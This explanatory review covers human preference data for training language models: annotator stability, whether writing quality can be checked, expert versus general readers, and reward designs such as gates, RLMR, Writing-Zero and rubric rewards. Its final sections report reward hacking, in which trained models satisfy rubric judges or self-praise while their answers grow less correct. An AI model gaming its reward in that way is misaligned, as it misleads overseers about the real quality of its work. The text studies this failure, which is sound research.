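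People can also hold a stable general view but apply it less consistently. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But when they rated and ranked four models in the same session, the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time.

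Asking people to confirm an earlier answer is a weak test of whether their preference is stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose between answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it and asked them to explain why. They did not object in 91% of 200 such cases. They saw only one answer while explaining, so they may have forgotten the details, and some of their explanations still fitted their original choice. The experiment gives more reason to doubt confirmation as a test than to doubt the original choices.

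A person whose answers change on a repeat test may still have a view. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into passages and labelled what each contributed to the story, then repeated the task months later. The second time, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but changed many labels. The changes followed a pattern, with much the same sequence of labels starting one step earlier or later. This is only one reader, but it shows how someone can reread a text thoughtfully and still fail a repeat test.

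Removing people who change their minds can therefore remove real but unsettled views. How much this matters depends on which of their judgments the developer removes. Suppose 100 people compare a warm letter with a plain one twice. Fifty choose the warm letter both times, 30 choose the plain one both times, and 20 switch. The warm letter wins 120 votes to 80, or 60%. Without the switchers, it wins 100 to 60, or 62.5%. Each switcher voted once for each letter, so dropping those votes leaves the lead at 40 and only makes opinion look more settled. Dropping all of the switchers' judgments is riskier, because someone torn about warmth may have firm views on religious language.

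### Whether a better noise model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree with the objection that unstable answers are just noise, which a better statistical model can handle. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. But they argue that the usual models assume random errors that cancel out, while wording and presentation can push many people in the same direction. They would welcome models that account for these effects, but developers first have to identify those effects.

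Whether people without settled views answer at random or follow a shared habit matters more than whether their answers count as non-attitudes. Suppose 100 people compare a warm letter with a longer, plain one. Sixty have settled views, and 42 of those prefer the warm letter. If the other 40 choose at random, the warm letter's share falls from 70% to about 62%, but it still wins. If those 40 always pick the longer letter, the plain letter wins by 58 to 42.

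Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a public dataset, trained reward models on the result, and found that it also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. Because the errors were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often annotators produce such a pattern.

Another reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that RLHF works. They answer that the faults may be harmless in ordinary use, or that people's evaluations of the finished models may have the same faults. Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM gives some support to both sides. They trained one model on everyone's PRISM ratings and another that also learned each person's tastes. Two years later, participants who didn't know which model was which chose these models' first answers 28.5% and 31.8% of the time, against 22.0% for the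 model without this training, so the old ratings clearly contained something lasting. But the trained models wrote longer answers, and adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of the model trained on everyone's ratings. This matters because a preference for longer answers can be stable and still be bad to train on.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 project. That is enough to estimate the stability of a whole dataset, but individual annotators are harder to judge. They recommend a minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items, but even with 20, someone whose true rate of agreement is 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

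The researchers didn't retrain a reward model, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering out or reweighting unstable judgements would improve one. To find out, a developer could train one reward model without the unstable judgements and another without an equal number of randomly chosen judgements, then see which better predicts what people choose after they have had time to think.

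## Whether writing quality can be checked

Even if a reader consistently prefers the same short story over the course of a month, a developer can still ask whether it is better written than the alternative. Teachers who grade essays, editors who reject manuscripts and juries who award prizes mostly believe that such questions have better and worse answers, but they can't look up those answers as they could look up a departure time in a timetable.

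There are three main views of what their verdicts are about:

- Good writing is a matter of taste. Readers report what they like, and a developer can only count the reports.
- Good writing meets a standard that trained readers can detect. Other readers can be wrong about a story, much as an untrained ear can be wrong about whether a piano is in tune.
- Good writing is a bundle of qualities. Some have a public test and some don't, and the overall verdict depends on how much weight each quality gets.

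Whom a developer should hire depends on what writing quality is. If it is taste, the developer should sample the people who will read the model's answers. If there is a standard, a few good critics are more useful than a large crowd. If quality is a combination of separate qualities, the developer may need different people to judge different ones, and a program may be enough to check some of them.

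### Hume's wine tasters

The classic defence of a standard is *Of the Standard of Taste*, by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume thinks common sense supports a standard, because people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume is answering the view that a thousand people's different feelings about a poem can all be right, because a feeling "has a reference to nothing beyond itself", whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact can be true.

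His solution is that beauty is a feeling, but certain qualities in a work tend to produce it, and some people notice those qualities better than others. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

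Hume says a good judge has this kind of delicacy, along with good sense, practice, wide experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For him, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

The obvious objection is that this is circular. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. A developer could make the same mistake by hiring annotators who like the stories the researchers like, then citing those annotators as evidence that the stories are good.

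Hume partly answers this by treating a person's good sense and prejudice as questions of fact, which people can investigate without mentioning poetry. Delicacy is harder to check because it means noticing the qualities that make a work good or bad. Windsor argues that Hume escapes the circle through the test of time, which doesn't require anyone to identify the good critics first. Homer, for example, pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased readers in Hume's London. Critics can draw general rules from works that last like this, and a person shows delicacy by spotting where another work follows or breaks those rules.

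The test of time does break the circle, but it is slow and unreliable. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and regained it only in the early twentieth, so anyone who applied the test in 1850 would have got the wrong answer. Whether a work survives also depends on schools, translators and luck. And the test can't help a developer choose between two stories that a model has just written.

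Windsor also points out that the key in the wine story proves only that the barrel contained iron and leather, not that they made the wine worse or that the wine was otherwise good. A developer could run a similar test on annotators, for example by taking a story with one narrator, inserting a sentence about something the narrator couldn't know, and seeing who notices. This would be a public test of how closely they read, but it wouldn't show how much the slip spoils the story.

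Hume allows that some differences in taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being at fault at any age. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes these differences, so the judges don't have to agree. On that reading, a panel of critics that splits 60–40 over two condolence letters may have done its job, and the developer should record the split.

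### Which parts of writing have a test

Much of what people call writing quality can be tested, at least in part.

| Quality | A possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | A dictionary and a named style guide | Dialect and deliberate mistakes |
| Facts | A reliable source | Which facts the text should include |
| Length | A word count | What length suits the text |
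| Comprehension | Questions put to a sample of the intended readers | Whether the text was worth understanding |
| Consistency | Comparing statements about the same person or event | Whether a contradiction is intentional |
| Clichés | Counting phrases on an agreed list | Whether a stock phrase suits the speaker |
| Originality | Overlap with existing texts | Whether the new material is any good |
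| Emotional effect | A poll of readers | Whether the text deserved the reaction |
| Voice | No agreed procedure | Nearly everything |

A single writing request can combine requirements that differ in how easily they can be checked. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who needs a graduation speech that has at least 600 words, contains two detailed stories, ends with the name Wang Chen and is not a string of empty slogans. A program can count the words and find the name, and any reader can count the stories, but people will disagree about what makes a slogan empty.

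Comprehension can be checked, but it is easy to mistake for an opinion because testing it requires readers. Suppose 100 patients read one leaflet about when to take a medicine and 100 similar patients read another. If 80 of the first group and 55 of the second then correctly answer questions about when to take it, the first leaflet is clearer for patients like these, even if most of them say they prefer the second. A readability formula is much easier to use than a test with readers. The SMOG index, for instance, estimates difficulty from the number of syllables in words. Everyone who applies it to a text gets the same score, but the score doesn't show whether anyone understood the text.

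Tests of originality have a similar weakness. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) describes a "Creativity Index" that gives a text a higher score when less of it can be rebuilt from snippets found on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30%. That drop is a useful warning about the training, but a page of random words would also score high, so the index measures novelty but not whether the novelty is worth having.

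Voice is the hardest quality to test because nobody can say exactly what to look for. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied which qualities one language model can convey to another in words. One model labelled texts by following an instruction, such as to mark whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the texts and labels and tried to write the instruction the first model had followed. The researchers then used both instructions to label new texts and measured how well the labels matched.

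They tried this with about 1,200 concepts. The models captured local patterns, such as the surprise ending, well. Stronger models might also capture qualities of a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent. Judging by the trend, even much stronger models would probably struggle with some concepts, including "comic voice". Yet people showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that were hard for the models.

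People can therefore agree about a quality that models can't describe to one another, which is a reason not to dismiss voice as personal taste. But this agreement doesn't make voice checkable. A public test needs a procedure that someone can state in advance, and asking people who can recognize voice brings back the problem of choosing the judges.

### What trained and general readers preferred

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how much the choice of judges matters. In the study, 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each piece was up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie.

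The same 28 writers then judged pairs of one human passage and one AI passage, though never their own work. So did 516 college-educated readers recruited online. They chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style, without knowing the source of either. In one condition, the models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

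| AI passages and question | Trained readers choosing AI | Their kappa | General readers choosing AI | Their kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 0.58 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 0.67 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 0.54 | 80% | 0.26 |

(The percentages for prompted text are conversions from the paper's odds ratios, which make the gaps look larger. The odds ratio for trained readers on quality is 0.13. It divides the odds that they chose an AI passage by the odds that they chose a human one, so it corresponds to choosing AI about 27% of the time.)

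Trained and general readers gave opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted text, but the trained readers agreed with each other more often. If chance agreement is calculated from the shares in the table, two trained readers picked the same passage about 77% of the time, compared with about 55% for two general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to diverse tastes. Careless reading may explain some of it but not all, because random choices would have brought the general readers' 57% closer to 50%.

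Fine-tuning shifted both groups' preferences towards AI writing, and the trained readers now preferred it too. A "standard that trained readers detect" therefore doesn't always favour human writers. One possible reason is that trained readers had been recognising AI text and marking it down. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Prompted passages with higher detection scores did worse with trained readers, and features such as clichés explained about 16% of that link.

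People's beliefs about who wrote a text can change how they rate it. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg compared three stories from literary journals with three by ChatGPT, as The Indian Express reports in *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. People rated the AI stories higher, but they also rated a story higher when told that a human had written it, whether or not this was true. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes a similar result with identical texts. Since a label doesn't change the prose, these ratings partly measure something other than the prose.

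*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, January 2026) is a follow-up that examines readers' reasons. Experts preferred human passages in 82.7% of cases when the models had only prompts, and AI passages in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The study isn't an independent replication. It has 28 expert judges, as the 2025 paper did, and its 131 general readers bring the total to 159, the number of readers given in an early abstract of that paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do (human) readers prefer AI writers?* (2025).

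The reasons readers gave for their choices are more informative than the percentages. General readers praised flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The two groups may have meant different things by the "better" passage. General readers may also be the right judges of clarity, since a text isn't clear if most of its intended readers can't follow it.

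Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing. Some began to see the value of writing in the writer's process and intentions instead of the finished text. That view is coherent, but a blind comparison of passages can't measure value of that kind.

All three models in these studies are long out of date, so the results are better evidence about readers than about how well AI now writes. Evidence on newer models is thin. SmarterX, a company blog, describes a quiz that put passages from Claude Opus 4.5 beside work by writers including Cormac McCarthy and Hilary Mantel, and readers struggled to tell them apart. The passages were only a few sentences long, and the writer Ben Mauk objected that literature depends on voice and ideas sustained over thousands of words.

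### What agreement among experts can show

The strongest evidence for a standard in these results may be the trained readers' agreement after fine-tuning. Their kappa on quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, although the detection program could no longer pick out the AI passages, so recognising AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI won only 58% of the quality comparisons, so the readers tended to agree about particular passages, not just about whether AI was better or worse. (The paper says agreement increased, but its figure for style fell slightly. If the paper swapped the two new figures by mistake, agreement rose on both questions, and kappa on quality is 0.54 instead of 0.67.)

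At a kappa of 0.67, two trained readers choosing between two passages pick the same one about 84% of the time. If each pair of passages had a correct answer and the readers erred independently, this rate would fit each reader being right about 91% of the time, since $0.91^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.84$. But the readers could agree just as often without any correct answer if they had learned to like the same things.

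They had plenty of opportunity to do so, since all 28 lived in the United States, were between 25 and 35 years old, and came from a small group of programmes. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) cite research that found the required reading in such programmes to be very uniform. They take this as a sign that people's preferences for creative work converge, but it could equally show that the programmes teach the same taste. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl's observation that the programmes' slogan was "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and "find your voice" by the 1970s. Graduates from each period might agree among themselves but disagree with those from the other. In Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech study, detailed guidelines similarly raised agreement, but this didn't show that the guidelines were right.

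A better test would compare experts whose training has little in common, such as American novelists, Nigerian editors and Chinese critics reading in translation. If they still agreed, shared training would be a poor explanation, but shared human psychology could still explain it. The remaining dispute would be philosophical. Hume would accept a standard based on shared psychology, because he thinks the standard comes from how human minds respond under good conditions, but someone who wants quality to be independent of any reader's response would not.

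Marco and colleagues partially compare groups of readers. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and judgements from 101 readers, ranging from business students to literary critics. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, predictability and changes in emotion, and used these features to train a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. The mostly non-expert cluster gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the mostly expert cluster gave more weight to how themes develop, variety of expression and the story's emotional course.

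This supports the idea that experts attend to different things. It is weaker evidence about training because each dataset had only one kind of reader. The critics and the business students read different stories and scored them on different criteria, and either difference could have affected the clusters. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers.

Experts' agreement can be evidence that most graduates of these programmes would prefer a passage, which a poll could check. Concluding that the passage is better also requires accepting that these graduates are suitable judges. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of Spanish microfiction, also found that experts and enthusiasts judged differently, and it recommends combining the two. Averaging their scores would be a mistake if the experts are judging voice while the enthusiasts are judging how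 enjoyable the story is. Reporting both scores would show that difference.

### Removing the obvious faults

If writing quality has several parts, a researcher can try to remove the checkable ones and see what is left. Ying and colleagues tried this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts in response to prompts for poems, speeches, product reviews and other kinds of writing. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers paired texts if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators favoured the same text.

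They tested four standard reward models, which give only a score. On average, these chose the annotators' preferred text 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Language models that were simply asked to pick the better of the two texts averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict, reached 81.8%. The paper concludes that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning.

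The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The average of all six scores is about 65%. Written reasoning doesn't guarantee a high score, since OpenAI's o3, a model built to reason at length, scored 48.1% in English as an untrained judge.

The low score has problems too. The paper's English results for two of the standard models, Nvidia's AceMath and the much larger Skywork-Gemma, are identical in seven of eight genres and have the same average, 46.8%. They differ only in functional documents, with 48.0% and 49.0%. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so one row is probably a copying error. Even if the corrected score were 60%, the overall average would rise only to about 54%.

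An average near 50% doesn't mean every model was guessing. One standard model, RM-Mistral, scored 62.6% in English, and guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost never produce that score. AceMath was developed for mathematics, so its poor judgment of poems is unsurprising. The paper also emphasizes large swings between genres, such as 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Nearly every score for that genre is a multiple of one-eleventh, which suggests that it contained only 11 pairs. Getting two or nine of 11 pairs right is weak evidence about any model.

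The pairs have more objective differences than the paper suggests. It describes them as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were much closer, at about 960 and 790, so a few very long preferred texts probably account for much of the gap between the averages. The preferred texts also varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones. Ying and colleagues see this variety as a mark of creativity, which they say takes many forms, while mediocre writing follows a pattern. Annotators may also have preferred some texts because they were fuller.

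Under the scoring guide, annotators also consider grammar, factual accuracy and whether the text follows the prompt, even though the filter was meant to remove texts with these faults. A text could score 1 for awkward wording or for being in the wrong language. The rejected Chinese texts had a median score of 1, so at least some of the comparisons may have been between good writing and plainly faulty writing.

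The annotators' agreement also has limited meaning. When three people each favour one of two texts, at least two of them must agree, so the two-out-of-three rule excludes a pair only when some annotators score the texts equally. The annotators had also spent eight hours learning the scoring guide and discussed their disagreements over 50 practice examples. This may have made them more careful readers, but it also taught them one idea of good writing. A reward model that disagrees with them may have learned from people with different taste.

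The benchmark therefore shows only that several reward models trained for other purposes were poor at predicting how these annotators would apply this guide. Standard reward models might still be able to learn preferences about writing.

### Predicting votes on Reddit

Fein and colleagues got much better results from the same kind of reward model by training it on readers' votes on stories. Their data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as the winner.

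Raw vote counts would have been misleading because earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner had appeared later, each story had at least ten votes, and the two totals clearly differed. Winners still tended to be longer, so they removed pairs until the winner was equally likely to be the shorter or the longer story. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

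| Method | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Generative reward model without written reasoning, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Generative reward model with written reasoning, trained on the votes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Small untrained models | About 56–60% |

Here, written reasoning made the trained model worse, which counts against the idea that judging creative work requires written reasoning. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model with written reasoning, partly on professional screenwriters' choices. It agreed with human judges 68% of the time. These figures come from different test sets, so they can't rank the methods, but together they suggest that it matters a great deal whether a model has learned from people like those whose judgments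 it has to predict.

A model that scores 78% usually predicts which story got more votes. Votes are public, so anyone can check its predictions. But each prediction is about how Reddit users voted, and it can be correct even if they voted for the worse story. In some of the prompts they tried, Fein and colleagues asked the untrained judges which story would get more upvotes from the Reddit community.

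Votes can differ from quality for several reasons. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes vote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. A reward model could therefore predict votes well by learning to give twists high scores. If a developer then used it to train a model that writes condolence letters, it would reward twists there too and make the letters worse.

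The researchers' follow-up shows how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the setting changes. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Forty-six crowdworkers compared the two and chose the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Some of what the model had learned carried over, but a 16-point lead is small for a comparison between the supposed best and worst of 64 stories.

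The crowdworkers' choices are votes too, so they don't show that the reward model was wrong about quality. Replacing the Reddit users or the crowdworkers with trained writers would change whose preferences the model learns to predict. A developer who counts that as checking quality has to accept Hume's claim that the right judges set the standard, and a higher prediction score would not support that claim.

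## Splitting a comparison into checkable and uncheckable parts

A developer can keep annotators' preference for warmth from outweighing the correct time in a timetable by asking about the time and the warmth separately. This doesn't require settling what good writing is. Coyne recommends separating every quality that a developer wants to train, with different annotators, instructions, quality checks and voting rules for each. He notes that even "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which may call for different judges. A better voting rule alone can't fix the problem, because it starts with the choice of annotators and questions.

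### From one question to several

For the train notes, the developer would start by listing what the user needs: the right time, few words, a friendly tone, and nothing missing that a traveller has to know. Each item becomes a question about that quality only, and each question goes to whatever can best answer it. (The ratings for friendliness are invented.)

| Question | Who or what answers | Note A | Note B |
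|---|---|---|---|
| Is the time right? | The timetable | Yes | No |
| How long is it? | A word count | 6 words | 16 words |
| Does it leave out anything a traveller needs, such as a change of platform? | Someone who works at the station | No | No |
| How friendly is it, from 0 to 1? | A representative group | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Even when people answer separate questions about two qualities, their judgment of one can affect their judgment of the other. Hosking and colleagues found that an answer's tone can affect how many factual errors people think it contains. Factual errors could also affect how people judge tone. A developer can reduce this second effect by writing the same time into both notes before asking anyone how friendly the notes are.

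Coyne cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which rating each aspect separately worked better than giving an overall rating. The study supports asking several questions, but it is weaker support for sending them to different people, which is the more expensive part of his proposal.

### Finding out what a dataset already measures

Many developers already have a large set of overall comparisons and would like to know which qualities are in it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find out without guessing the qualities in advance. It has three steps:

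1. Turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active for any one pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the difference in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values.
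3. Estimate how much each feature affects which answer people choose, holding length constant.

The last step fits the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z$ is how much more of the feature answer A has, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta$ is the effect of interest.

The first two steps don't use people's choices, so a developer can run them before paying annotators. They show which preferences a dataset could measure. If every pair contains two equally warm notes, no number of annotators will reveal a preference for warmth.

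Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also revealed some unwelcome preferences. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. Training a reward model on the relabeled data raised its score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%.

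A person still has to interpret the features. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked.

This method is also much better at finding annotators' tastes than their errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their numerical summaries of a text are unlikely to capture whether it is true. A developer using the method might learn that annotators like warm notes, but probably not that they accept wrong train times.

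### A weighted sum and a gate

Once the separate answers are in, the developer usually has to turn them back into one score. A weighted sum gives a share $\lambda$ of the score to the time and the rest to friendliness:

$$S = \lambda c + (1-\lambda)w,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the time is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $w$ is the friendliness rating. Note A scores $\lambda + 0.2(1-\lambda)$ and Note B scores $0.9(1-\lambda)$, so A wins only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.41. With a lower weight, the sum prefers the note with the wrong time.

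A higher weight may not be enough either. In a common form of training, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the group also contains Note C, which reads only "23:55."

| Note | Sum, 30% for time | Sum, 50% for time | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, right time | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
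| B: warm, wrong time | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C: curt, wrong time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group average | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, A scores higher than B, but B is still above average, so training makes both more likely. In this group, the time would need about 62% of the weight to push B below average, or about 71% if there were two copies of Note C. The weight needed therefore depends on what else the model writes.

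The gate in the last column gives any note with the wrong time a 0, and any note with the right time 1 plus its friendliness rating. Friendliness can decide between two correct notes, but it can't make up for a wrong time. If the model later writes a warm note with the time 23:40, that note will score higher than A.

If the timetable is out of date, the gate rejects every correct note, however many annotators object. A gate can also leave few answers to learn from. If an answer must pass ten independent checks and passes each one 90% of the time, only 35% of answers get through. And a gate rejects a note that is three words over the limit just as it rejects one that sends someone to the station too late. It is best kept for faults that should rule out an answer however good the rest of it is, and someone has to decide which faults those are.

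### A gate that adjusts to the group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the evaluation of creative writing between two models. One is a reward model trained on 200,000 pairs of texts, in each of which a person had chosen the better text. The other is a language model that lists the constraints in each prompt, such as a word limit, and passes a text only if it meets all of them.

When a text fails, RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from its writing score. The penalty has to be large enough to put every failing text below the group's average. Suppose $k$ of $n$ texts fail, and the best of these has a score of $r_{\max}$. After the penalty, the group's average is $(\sum r_i - k\delta)/n$. Requiring $r_{\max} - \delta$ to be at least $\gamma$ below that average gives

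$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum r_i}{n-k}.$$

In the paper's example, one of three texts fails with a score of 8, the three scores add up to 19, and $\gamma$ is 1. The penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$, which lowers the failing text's score to 4 and the average score to 5.

This is weaker than the gate for the train notes because it guarantees only that training makes failing texts less likely. If the other two texts had scored 9 and 2, the failing text would still rank above one that met every constraint.

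The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two tests measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Training reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Equal average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
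| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The clearest result is that training on either reward alone damaged what that reward didn't measure. The comparison between RLMR and the average is less conclusive because RLMR also discards groups that offer little to learn from, such as those in which every text fails. Without that step, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only slightly ahead of the average, though it kept its lead in following instructions. Liao and colleagues also tried only one set of weights for the average.

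People compared the models' texts for 200 prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained only on writing scores and 33.5% against the model trained on the average. Ties were counted separately, so a model can win less than half of its comparisons and still win more than it loses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75% but no explanation of how it relates to these figures.

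RLMR separates the checkable from the uncheckable less neatly than its design suggests. The people who chose between texts considered how well each followed the instructions, so the writing score includes some of what the check is meant to measure. The check is also a language model's opinion, and the constraints it covers can include a writing style.

One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about strict gates. A doctor wants a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply must open and close with given sentences, word for word. The model trained only on writing scores produced a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. The model trained on the average included both sentences but wrote stiffly between them and got 2. A strict gate would have ranked the second letter higher because the first lacked the required opening.

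### A "verifiable" reward made of preferences

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) say they turn subjective assessments of writing into verifiable rewards. They trained a generative reward model that reads two texts, writes out principles and a critique, and scores each text from 0 to 10. The model received a reward of 1 when it gave the higher score to the text people had preferred, and −1 when it gave that text the lower score.

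As with the votes on Reddit stories, a correct prediction shows only which text people chose. The judge also wasn't especially good at predicting these choices. Its predictions matched people's choices on 57.5% of pairs in a test of creative writing and 54.8% in a test of everyday writing, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on more data.

Training with the less accurate judge nevertheless produced a better writing model. In each group of answers, Jia and colleagues picked one at random as a reference and rewarded the answers that the judge scored above it. This raised the model's score on their own test from 1.23 to 3.84. The model trained with the ordinary reward model reached only 2.83. It scored higher on WritingBench, but some of its text was gibberish, and its answers contained much more text praising or explaining themselves.

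A related model started from one that had already learned to imitate good answers. In 166 comparisons, people preferred the new model's texts 47 times and the starting model's 13 times, and saw no difference in 106. They also preferred its texts to those of a version trained with the ordinary reward model by 28 to 18, with 120 ties, but that difference could easily be chance. The method seems to make a preference harder to exploit, but the preference still can't be checked the way a fact can.

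### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits a judgement much further, into a list of separate criteria for grading an answer. Gunjal and colleagues call training on such lists "rubrics as rewards". A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. (Some rubrics also subtract points for faults.)

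Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways this can fail. The judge may give credit that an answer hasn't earned, or the rubric may leave out something important. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training and asked three stronger models whether the answers really met them. With a weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

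The judge made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. A better judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Using a better judge didn't fix the rubrics' omissions. Judges given a rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the original model's. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that an answer meets by mentioning something. Its answers became less correct, concise and relevant.

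*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the sum. It trained a small model on medical questions and used another language model to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well the answers meet detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet criteria written by doctors and not used in training.

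| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

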